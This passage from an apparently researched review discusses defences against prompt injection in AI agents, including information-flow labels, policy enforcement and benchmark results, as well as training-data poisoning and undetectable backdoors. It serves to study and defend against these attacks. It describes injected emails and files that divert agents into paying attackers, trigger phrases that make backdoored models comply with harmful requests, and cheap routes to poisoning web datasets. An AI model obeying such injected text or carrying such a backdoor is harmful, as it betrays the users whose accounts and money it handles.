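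This is a good design, but the tracking is difficult to get right. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies several gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One occurs when a program changes a public variable only if a secret condition holds. Anyone who sees the variable unchanged can infer that the condition was false, but CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. Researchers first described this problem in the 1970s.

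Another gap lies outside the interpreter, where an ordinary loop that does no tracking starts a new attempt when a program fails. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. The privileged model also receives error messages from earlier attempts. CaMeL censors these messages, but there is no formal guarantee that this is enough.

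When a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into a longer text, the result counts as trusted, so a policy that requires trusted text may accept words that a stranger wrote. Garby and colleagues mention this gap only in a footnote, but it is probably the most relevant one for prompt injection.

These are faults in the tracking, not reports of real attacks, and some look fairly easy to fix. Qu and colleagues found that CaMeL fully enforces their data-flow property. That may be true of the design, but these faults show that it isn't true of all the code. CaMeL also has no theorem ruling out further gaps. Its only precise definition is its Python code, and Debenedetti and colleagues themselves called formalisation a crucial direction for further work.

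### A programming language with labels built in

Garby and colleagues wanted the guarantee to cover any agent a developer might write, so they designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value has a label. In the simplest version, a label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. Ordinary data has the empty set as its label. When values are combined, the result's label is the union of their labels.

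Labels also depend on a program's decisions. If the program takes a branch because of a secret, everything it computes in that branch gets the label S. If it then tries to add a message to a conversation that is still public, the interpreter stops it. This deals with the first gap in CaMeL, although somebody may still learn something from seeing the program stop.

Each conversation with a model has a label, which is the join of the labels of all the messages the program has sent in it. The model's reply gets this label. If the reply is code and the program runs it, everything the code computes gets the label too. Even if untrusted text controls what code the model writes, the results of that code are therefore still labeled untrusted.

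Programs can also `clear` a conversation, which empties it, or `fork` it, which makes a temporary copy and later discards it. A quarantined model is then a fork that begins with a clear. The program opens the email and asks its question in the fork, then keeps the answer and leaves the main conversation unchanged. Developers can therefore write the dual-LLM pattern in a few lines and change it to suit the task, whereas FIDES and CaMeL build the pattern into their design.

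Garby and colleagues also wrote Randori, an agent in LLMbda. To deal with the problem of retries, the model first writes a plan, tests it on made-up data and repairs it until it runs without errors. The error messages are safe for the model to read because no stranger wrote the made-up data. The model then writes a final version of the plan, which the system runs on the real data.

### What the LLMbda theorem guarantees

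The main theorem concerns noninterference, the property that changing untrusted inputs cannot change trusted outcomes. Noninterference is harder to define for language models than for ordinary programs because the same inputs can give different outcomes.

Suppose an assistant decides from trusted data alone whether to send a reminder, and sends one 60% of the time. If the program always finishes, the theorem guarantees that replacing a harmless email in the inbox with a malicious one doesn't change the probability of any trusted outcome. The assistant still sends a reminder 60% of the time, however persuasive the malicious email is.

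Programs don't always finish, however. They can run forever, or the interpreter can stop them for breaking a policy, and the probabilities of the outcomes then add up to less than 1. For these programs, the theorem guarantees that there is some ω for which

μ(v) ≤ ω(v) and ν(v) ≤ ω(v) for every v, and Σ ω(v) ≤ 1.

With the harmless email, the assistant always finishes, and it sends a reminder with probability 0.6 and no reminder with probability 0.4. These add up to 1, so ω must equal μ, and neither probability can be higher with the malicious email. A stranger therefore can't raise the probability of a reminder to 0.7. But the theorem would allow a malicious email that makes the program fail whenever it would have decided against a reminder. The probabilities would then be 0.6 and 0, and every run that finished would send a reminder. An example like this suggests why Garby and colleagues,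 who at first tried a definition that compared only the runs that finish, found that it was the wrong one.

They also prove a limit on how much can change in this way:

½ Σ |μ(v) − ν(v)| ≤ ½ [(1 − Σ μ(v)) + (1 − Σ ν(v))].

The left side is the total variation distance from Pant and colleagues' proof, and the right side is the average probability of not finishing. In the example, both are 0.2. If the assistant fails to finish at most 1% of the time with either email, the distance can't exceed 0.01. A stranger may still be able to stop the assistant from working, but that is mainly a loss of availability.

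The proof uses a second version of the program that replaces any computation with an empty value as soon as its label shows that it depends on untrusted data. This version never uses the contents of the email, so it behaves the same with either email. It also reaches each trusted outcome at least as often as the real program, because it skips steps where the real program might get stuck. Its probabilities therefore serve as ω.

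This result is much stronger than a low attack success rate because it holds for any model, even one that an attacker has completely hijacked, and for any program in the language that doesn't deliberately relabel untrusted data as trusted. It is probably the clearest evidence that Raghavan and Schneier's pessimism applies to the model but not necessarily to the whole system.

Garby and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, which also verified Bhatt and colleagues' mathematics. They wrote the interpreter in Lean too, and proved that it produces each outcome with exactly the probability that the language's definition requires. For this proof, they imagined a list of the model's reply to every possible conversation. Given such a list, the interpreter is deterministic, and choosing the list at random restores the probabilities. They believe theirs is the first agent software whose machine-checked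 security theorems cover the program that actually calls the model.

### Endorsement

Agents sometimes need to treat something from an email as trusted. LLMbda's `endorse` command, which can remove U from a value's label but leaves S unchanged, allows this. It serves a similar purpose to the procedures Clark and Wilson's model uses to accept outside data.

In Garby and colleagues' example, a quarantined model sorts an incoming email into one of a fixed set of categories. A policy requires the subject line of the automatic reply to be trusted, so the program endorses the category before using it there. The sender can therefore influence only the choice of category. Endorsing a free-text summary would be far riskier, because the sender could influence every word.

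FIDES's policy of allowing untrusted text in a message has much the same effect as endorsing the text of every message. An individual endorsement, however, applies to only one value at one point in a program, where a reviewer can find it and ask whether it is justified.

Endorsement also weakens the theorem. For programs that use it, Garby and colleagues prove only that secrets cannot influence public results, no matter what a stranger writes or the program endorses. The original theorem about trusted results is false for these programs, because the endorsed category is a trusted value that depends on the email. A developer who wants integrity from such a program has to examine each endorsement and decide whether the influence it allows is tolerable.

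In Randori, the model itself decides what to endorse when it writes the plan, before it has read any untrusted data, so a stranger can't ask it for an endorsement. It may still endorse too much, for example the whole contents of a file that a stranger has edited. Garby and colleagues describe ways to restrict endorsement, such as preventing endorsed code from producing further code that endorses more data.

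### What people still have to get right

All these guarantees depend on labels that somebody assigned. A developer might label emails from colleagues as trusted, since mail servers can often authenticate the sender's address, but emails from a criminal who has taken over a colleague's account would then be trusted too. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document from U to T after a detector finds no injection in it. The guarantee would then be only as reliable as the detector, and they warn against relying too much on detectors.

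The tool policies have to check the right parts of each action. Garby and colleagues give an example in which a user wants to send Bob a reminder about a meeting, but an injected postscript in Bob's email asks for a cancellation instead. An ordinary agent, with everything in one conversation, sent the cancellation. A version that wrote its plan first sent the reminder, and its policy required the subject and body to be trusted. The plan also took Bob's address from the email. The theorem applied to this program, and the address was correctly labelled as untrusted, but the policy had no rule about recipients, so a different postscript might have sent the reminder to somebody else.

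Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that writing such policies is hard and that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary action is safe. They recommend strict policies with explicit exceptions. Their guarantee is that the system enforces the policy people wrote, even if that policy is careless.

The software that enforces the policies also has to work. Bhattarai and Vu list a parser, the policy engine, the labelling software, the tool adapters and an audit log that nobody can rewrite, and they want none of these to contain a language model. LLMbda's proofs cover its interpreter, but people still have to trust Lean and the computer it runs on, for the reasons Thompson gave in 1984. The proofs don't cover the code that contacts the model over the network, or real tools, because LLMbda represents tools and data sources as parts of the program. A mail server that sends messages to the wrong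 people could break the guarantee even though the theorem would still hold.

The LLMbda theorems also assume that the model's reply depends only on chance and the current conversation. If a service kept a memory across conversations, the model might still be able to use a stranger's email after the conversation containing it was cleared. A developer would have to turn the memory off or label it.

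Finally, the systems trust the user's request. FIDES labels both the request and the developer's instructions T by default. If a user pastes a stranger's message into the request, the system therefore trusts the stranger's words as much as the user's. The main model can also misunderstand an honest request. If the user has two managers and the model addresses a message to the wrong one, the policy allows it because every label is T. Costa and colleagues point out that models make such mistakes even when all the data is trusted.

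### Influence and truth

A label records where a value came from, and noninterference limits what can influence it. Neither depends on whether the value is correct. If the company directory lists the wrong address for the manager, the address is still labeled T and the assistant will use it. A stranger's email correctly reporting that a supplier has gone bankrupt is still labeled U.

This matters most for the summary. Suppose the stranger's email claims that Project X is on schedule when it is months late, and the quarantined model includes the claim. FIDES labels the summary U but lets the assistant send it to the manager, because the policy allows untrusted text. The assistant has acted properly, sending the right kind of message to the right person, but the message is false.

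The manager may not be able to tell which parts of the summary came from a stranger, since all of it arrives from the user's account. Bhattarai and Vu call it provenance laundering when information loses its original uncertainty as it passes through several stages. A speculation in one document is stated as fact in a summary and then becomes an assumption in an analysis. If the manager also has an assistant, and that assistant labels mail from colleagues as trusted, the stranger's claim enters it with the label T. To prevent this, the two assistants would have to send labels along with their messages.

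## Experiments on what enforced integrity stops and what it costs

An email assistant that refuses everything never makes a forbidden tool call, so proving that an assistant can't make one doesn't show how useful it is. Researchers have therefore tested systems with enforced policies on simulated tasks, with and without attacks. The systems stop nearly every injection, but they often complete a quarter to a half fewer tasks when their policies are switched on.

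### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank account and the messaging program Slack, with 97 user tasks in all. In one task, the user asks the agent to check the reviews of a Paris hotel and book it if its rating is above 4.

AgentDojo also has a list of attackers' goals, such as getting the agent to send the user's money to somebody else. It pairs every goal with every user task in the same setting, which makes 949 pairs in a recent version. For each pair, it plants a request for the attacker's goal in data the agent will read. After each run, a program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

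The automatic checks are sometimes wrong. Costa and colleagues found that an agent that couldn't see any hotel ratings still passed some travel tasks by guessing a good hotel. The attacks also come from fixed templates. This limitation matters less for a system whose guarantee holds whatever the model does, but it makes it hard to tell how much protection the guarantee adds.

### FIDES with its policies on

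AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them to test FIDES. They labelled a type of data untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. For example, if one attack used the body of an email, all email bodies were labelled untrusted. A real developer would have to guess which data attackers will use.

With GPT-4o and no policies, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner, which puts everything it reads into one context. FIDES without its policy checks allowed 21, because the main model could still read a hidden variable and follow injected instructions in it. With policies on, no injection succeeded against either planner. The labels and policies are therefore enough to stop these attacks, and FIDES's hidden variables serve to make the agent more useful.

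These counts include manual corrections. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies on, but Costa and colleagues discounted them. In general, they excluded tool calls that the policy had blocked, actions that it allowed, and injections that only changed what the assistant said, such as one that made it praise a particular destination. This is a fair way to test whether the policies work, but a user might still consider an attack successful if it made the assistant pass on a stranger's travel tip.

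The table shows utility without attacks. The averages count each setting equally.

| Setting | GPT-4o: basic, no policies | GPT-4o: basic, policies on | GPT-4o: FIDES, policies on | o1: basic, no policies | o1: basic, policies on | o1: FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% | 70% | 48% | 65% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 82% | 75% | 68% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 96% | 38% | 56% |
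| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% | 84% | 44% | 61% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES beats a basic planner under the same policies by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Compared with an agent that has no policies, FIDES scores 34 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1.

Some of this loss comes from the model and some from the policies. Costa and colleagues count about 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks as data dependent, like booking a hotel only if its rating is above 4, compared with 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. FIDES should therefore be able to complete 56% of banking tasks and 57% of Slack tasks under these policies, and with o1 it completed 56% and 54%. A better model would gain little in either setting unless the policies changed too. In workspace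 and travel, the model probably causes most of the remaining failures, for instance by confusing variable names.

### How much the policies add

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, their LLMbda agent, in AgentDojo's banking setting, where 16 user tasks and nine attacks make 144 pairs. They ran each pair three times on each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs, and only two attacks succeeded.

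They then asked which part of the design stopped attacks. In 97 of the pairs, the attacker needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. If the user wants a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment, and an injection comes too late to add one, so labels are unnecessary. In the other 47 pairs, the plan already contains something the attacker can use, for example because the user and the attacker both want a payment made. Both successful attacks were in this group, which accounts for 423 of the runs.

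So two-thirds of the benchmark doesn't test the labels at all, and the remaining third may not test them much. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the group of 47 with its policy checks switched off, it still resisted attack in all 141 runs with GPT-5.2 and in 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5. That left very few successful attacks for the policies to prevent.

CaMeL also let through two attacks in the supposedly easy group when its checks were off. In both cases the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote its program before reading the file, but the program called whichever tool each instruction named, so planning first did not stop the file's author from controlling the tools.

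*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents a harder test. In its system, ELBA, the model writes programs in Haskell, where a program's type limits what it can do. Software rejects any program of the wrong type before it runs, and an existing library tracks labels while accepted programs run.

ELBA reads all outside data through subagents, which the main agent starts as needed. Each subagent inherits its parent's restrictions, and the parent can tighten them but not relax them. Unlike FIDES's quarantined model, a subagent can use tools, but its privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the data it has read. This extends the guarantee to a group of agents, as long as they all run inside the same typed program.

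In the Slack setting, the four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all 105 standard attacks even without policies. So that the test no longer depended on an attack deceiving the model, the researchers replaced a subagent's entire prompt with the data containing the injection whenever it read one. The attacker's instructions were then the only ones the subagent had. Each model went through 735 such runs. Without policies, the agents resisted between 425 and 621 injections, depending on the model. With policies, they resisted all 735. AgentDojo had scored 29 of the runs with policies as successful attacks, but Zhou and colleagues checked these by hand and found that the scores were wrong.

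This test is better evidence than a perfect score on the standard attacks because it simulates an attacker who has already taken over the subagent. Its result is also consistent with the proofs.

### The tasks that policies rule out

In the same runs, ELBA completed between 294 and 351 of the 735 tasks with policies on, and between 494 and 558 without them. Each model completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks with policies on. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which are far more capable than GPT-4o or o1, so better models have not eliminated this loss.

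Earlier tests gave a similar result. Garby and colleagues cite figures for ELBA, then called TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL in the banking setting without policies, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed 18 with either model.

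Randori seems to avoid this. With its policies always on, it completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 31 with MiMo-v2.5, about as many as CaMeL without policies. Garby and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as security with essentially no loss of utility. The 48 runs cover only 16 tasks, so the 95% confidence intervals extend about 20 percentage points either way. CaMeL without policies is also a weak baseline, because it still has to plan everything before reading. Costa and colleagues' basic planner, which can read as it goes, completed 99% of the banking tasks with the much older GPT-4o, though in a different test.

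Randori also gets some of its utility from endorsement. When Garby and colleagues took away the model's ability to endorse untrusted data, Randori's score fell from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5 and from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and then act on it, which is impossible if nothing in the file can become trusted. Endorsement makes these tasks possible by relaxing the policy for them.

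### Policies that a model writes

Several systems have the agent's own model write the policies. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested how well this works in *CapLite*, using 15 open models, 13 of which have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. Models this small can run on a laptop or phone, so people may well want to use them for private email.

In a system called Progent, the model writes a list of permissions that ordinary software enforces. In IPIGuard, the model writes a graph of planned tool calls, and in DRIFT, a sequence of steps with limits on their arguments. CaMeL's model writes a program, but people wrote the policies that its interpreter applies. Xu and colleagues ran each system on 13,935 attacked tasks and compared them with their own design, CapLite.

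| System | Successful attacks | Utility under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,322 | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |

When a model writes the permissions, its mistakes become security holes. Progent let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, IPIGuard on 13 and DRIFT on 11. On the four models where DRIFT let none through, it completed less than 10% of the tasks, so it was safe mostly because it did little. Progent's permissions were also too strict in places, and blocked at least a quarter of the attempts to send, create or change something. CaMeL was much safer, but with one model 68% of its runs ended without a working program. It used over three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, partly because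 of its repeated attempts at repair.

Under Progent, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% with the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. The undefended agent's rate also rose. Xu and colleagues attribute this to larger models being easier to attack with prompt injection, and say the policies these models write don't make up for it. Leading commercial models are far larger than any of these and might write better policies.

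CapLite uses fixed rules to derive the policy from the tool descriptions. The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any data. The software then carries out an action only if every recipient, amount, account and web address in it appears exactly in the user's request, so "Send Alice £50" can never become a payment to anyone else. The rules don't cover dates or message text, so an injection could still move a booking to the wrong day.

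CapLite asks for confirmation if the user describes a recipient without naming them. Nobody was there to answer in these tests, so every such question counted as a failure. These questions account for only about a tenth of the failures on tasks without attacks. More often, the small model left out an action the task needed.

### Counting approvals

How often an agent needs the user's approval may be a better comparison than utility. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that many real agents ask the user before doing anything consequential. Earlier papers required enforced agents to finish without any help, but compared them with undefended agents that in effect had unlimited approvals. An enforced agent needs to ask only when an action would break its policy, so it might interrupt the user less often than an agent that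 asks before every consequential action.

An agent's approval load is the total number of actions that need approval across the tasks it completes. Its completion rate at k, or TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that it completes with at most k approvals each. For example, if an agent completes three out of four tasks, with 0, 1 and 4 approvals, its approval load is 5, its TCR@0 is 25% and its TCR@1 is 50%.

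Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also built FIDES, used these measures on AgentDojo. They also introduced Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose model knows the policies and labels and can plan around them. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 48 | 24% |
| Basic, with labels and policies | 32 | 36% |
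| FIDES | 19 | 50% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59% |

Enforcement helps on this measure, since Prudentia completes more than twice as many tasks unaided as the basic agent. But the gain would be smaller against an agent like Claude Code in auto mode, where the user sees few requests.

Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that each run would have needed, without testing any users, and assumed that users would grant the honest requests and refuse the malicious ones. That assumption is optimistic, given how few of the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command. The count also leaves out failed tasks, in which the agent often kept trying the same forbidden action, so it understates how many requests a real user would see.

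Prudentia avoids some approval requests by asking the user to endorse data. If a trusted colleague's email contains ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, whereas another agent might ask about each job. That one approval covers everything in the email, so if a stranger added an eleventh job, the user has to notice it before endorsing the email, because the agent won't ask again.

Prudentia did best on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of the websites GitLab and Reddit. Injected instructions diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals and took about as many steps as the basic agent. It also completed at least as many tasks with every model, because injected instructions couldn't distract it. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the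 agent could do both without reading any text written by strangers.

### The altered payment file

The two attacks that succeeded against Randori were two runs of the same pair of user task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori endorsed the contents and paid the attacker. Without endorsement, it would have refused to make that payment, but it would also have refused to pay the genuine bill.

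Labels can't distinguish the honest file from the altered one, because both come from the same place and are labeled untrusted (U). A policy that uses only the action and its labels gets the same input in both cases, a payment with untrusted details, so it must either allow both payments or block both. The agent also hasn't obeyed an instruction that it should have treated as data, because the user told it to do what the file said.

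More detailed provenance would help with some versions of this attack. Costa and colleagues describe integrity labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data. If a stranger has edited a bill that only the supplier should have written, such a label could reveal the change, and so could an ordinary digital signature. Neither helps if the supplier is dishonest or someone has taken over the supplier's account. The agent then needs a fact from outside the file, such as a list of accounts the user has paid before.

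Garby and colleagues note that four independent systems had the same kind of failure, and take this as a sign that the systems have reached the limit of information-flow control. The failures were less alike than that suggests. Only Randori and CaMeL failed on the altered payment file, and CaMeL's developers had declared such attacks outside its scope. The cases from FIDES and from TACIT, a system that tracks permissions in the programming language Scala, involved text in the travel setting. TACIT's agent, for example, quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's words, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack. All four systems also used the same benchmark, so it isn't surprising that they failed some of the same tasks. The argument about labels is a better reason to believe in the limit, since it applies to any system that decides by source alone.

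CapLite would stop and ask, because the account number isn't in the user's request. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues tested it, checked whether the decision to pay was trusted, but not where the account number came from. If its quarantined model had copied a criminal's account number from an altered bill, the policy would have allowed the payment. None of the recorded attacks succeeded this way, but that wasn't because of the policy.

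### Fast, smart and secure

These results allow a rough test of Raghavan and Schneier's claim that a system can be only two of fast, smart and secure, if utility stands in for smart and the attack success rate for secure. Speed is harder to judge because Xu and colleagues counted tokens and Kolluri and colleagues counted steps, neither of which measures time directly.

CapLite fits the claim well. It was secure and used fewer tokens than an undefended agent, but completed only 29% of tasks under attack, compared with the undefended agent's 50%. CaMeL fits less well because, on the same small models, it used over five times as many tokens as CapLite but completed slightly fewer tasks, so giving up speed evidently doesn't guarantee a smarter system. It was nearly as secure as CapLite.

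Prudentia's results on WASP are a counterexample if posting comments counts as smart. FIDES in the workspace setting is perhaps a fairer counterexample. With o1, it completed 65% of ordinary office tasks, compared with 70% for the agent without policies, and no policy-violating attack succeeded. Its calls to the quarantined model add some delay, which Costa and colleagues didn't measure.

The claim holds up better for tasks in which a stranger's text has to determine what the agent does next. More computation doesn't help there, because data labelled U keeps that label however much a model processes it. These systems need either a person's approval, which is slow, or an independent record to check against. FIDES can also let a policy accept an untrusted yes or no, which might be enough for a task like booking the hotel. Costa and colleagues did not test that option, so nobody knows how much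 of the lost utility it would recover.

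## Experiments and proofs on poisoned training data and retrieved documents

FIDES and LLMbda label strangers' emails as untrusted, but not the model itself, which learned from billions of web pages that strangers wrote. If some of those pages planted a backdoor and the user's own request contains the trigger, the model's next tool call will still carry the label T. The policy then blocks the call only if it forbids that action no matter who asked. An assistant's integrity therefore depends partly on what its model learned in training, and also on the documents it looks up. Some defences against poisoning come with proofs, though mostly for small models or simple questions.

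### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, for instance, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by controlling 0.1% of it. Developers train larger models on more text, so if attackers needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At their standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed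 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, roughly how surprising a text is to a language model, and counted an increase of 50 as a success. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest training set would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. A likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets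 the larger amount of clean text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in other tests. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo further, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Using 100 times as much clean data made little difference. Complying with harmful requests is closer to what a real attacker would want, but the attacker would need access to a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset than the open web.

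The result's implications for leading models are less clear. Developers now train even small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. Souly and colleagues at most doubled their standard ratio, and only for their two smallest model sizes. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant as clean data grew more than 20-fold, but leading models' training sets are at least 50 times larger than the largest in the study.

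Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that made models write gibberish survived later training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they didn't plant their backdoors during pretraining. Teaching a model to forward a user's files in particular circumstances may also take more documents than teaching it to write gibberish.

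Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives attackers more places to put the same number of documents. That is plausible but goes beyond their experiments. Developers also have an advantage, because they can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to an attack. A filter could probably find 250 poisoned pages if they were gibberish, but fluent ones would be much harder to detect.

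### Getting poison into a dataset

An attacker also has to get the poison into somebody's training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this was cheap. Many publishers of image datasets distributed only a list of web addresses and captions, and left users to download the images. Some of the domain names had since expired, and anyone who bought one could put a different image at the old address. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60, and between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets studied for $1,000.

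Wikipedia had a different weakness. Its articles were copied in a predictable order for the snapshots that developers train on, so an attacker could have edited an article just before it was copied. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot would have kept the edit.

Carlini and colleagues recommended protecting the image datasets with cryptographic hashes, an ordinary integrity tool. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the publisher lists a hash beside each image's address, the downloading software can reject any image that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets added such checks after the researchers contacted their publishers. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested visiting articles in random order, or holding edits back until moderators had time to revert them.

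Checking hashes also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its images, so some good data is lost. It doesn't help if a page was already poisoned when the dataset's publisher first visited it, because the publisher will then record the hash of the poisoned version.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues measured what share of a dataset an attacker could buy, because the attacks known then often needed about 0.01% of the data. If a few hundred documents are enough at any scale, as the newer results suggest, the attacker may not need to buy anything. Anyone can publish a few hundred web pages, though the pages would still have to get through the developer's filters. As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this kind.

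### Backdoors that nobody can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a finished model can contain a backdoor that no one with realistic computing power could find by examining it. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few minor digits in the application.

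One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The company adds a component that treats some of the minor digits in an application as a signature on the rest of it. If the signature is valid, the component reverses the classifier's decision. Only the company has the private key needed to produce valid signatures. If the bank's tests turned up an application that the altered classifier and the original would decide differently, that application would have to contain a valid signature, and the bank would have forged it. So if forging signatures is infeasible, finding the backdoor by testing is too. However, a bank that studied the network's parameters might notice the extra component.

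Two other constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. They apply to simple networks whose training begins by drawing random numbers. The company runs the honest training program on the honest data, but draws the numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For one type of network, the problem is about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which some encryption meant to resist quantum computers also relies on. For the other, it is the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

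The result's scope is a bigger limitation than its assumptions, because cryptographers rely on similar assumptions elsewhere. The constructions that survive a full inspection cover networks far simpler than a language model. They also need a dishonest trainer, who has much more control than a stranger publishing web pages. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that existing statistical tests for poisoned data would probably detect a backdoor planted through the data. The result therefore matters less for a developer who trains on the open web than for a company that builds its email assistant on a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. That company can't count on a little further training to remove the backdoor, because the signature version can survive it.

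### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two members of that team and other colleagues later proved that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*). They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, meaning that the numbers wrap around after n − 1 as hours do on a clock. The program gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants x + y never asks for it directly. The user picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results:

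(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y.

If the errors are independent, all three calculations are right 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which has about a 1% chance at most of being wrong after 101 repetitions. An attacker who sabotaged the program's answer to one particular question would gain nothing, because the user asks it different questions.

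A similar trick can work for a trained model. If the right answers are close to a linear function of the input, the user can calculate the answer for one input from the model's answers at several random inputs. An attacker can corrupt the model on a few special inputs, but corrupting it on many ordinary ones would show up as poor accuracy in testing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this for linear functions, for polynomials, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees.

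The user can check everything the proofs assume about the model, but the proofs also assume that the right answers have a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about the data. Nobody seems to know of a suitable structure for an email assistant's work. For example, it is hard to see how to reconstruct a good summary of one email from summaries of other, random emails. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work for real models.

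### Votes that poison cannot change

Raghavan and Schneier argue that agents are untrustworthy partly because they orient by statistics and decide by probability. But a statistical decision can come with a certificate, a proof that the output would stay the same under any corruption up to a stated size.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies predictions against poisoning by dividing the training data into k separate shards, training one classifier on each, and having the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a shard based only on that example, so adding one example never moves another. A poisoned example therefore enters only one shard and can change at most one vote, whatever it contains.

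Suppose that 1,000 classifiers sort incoming email, and that 620 vote to call a message spam, 300 call it a newsletter and 80 call it personal. The worst thing one inserted example can do is to turn a spam vote into a newsletter vote, which reduces spam's lead by two. The number of inserted examples that the decision withstands is

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

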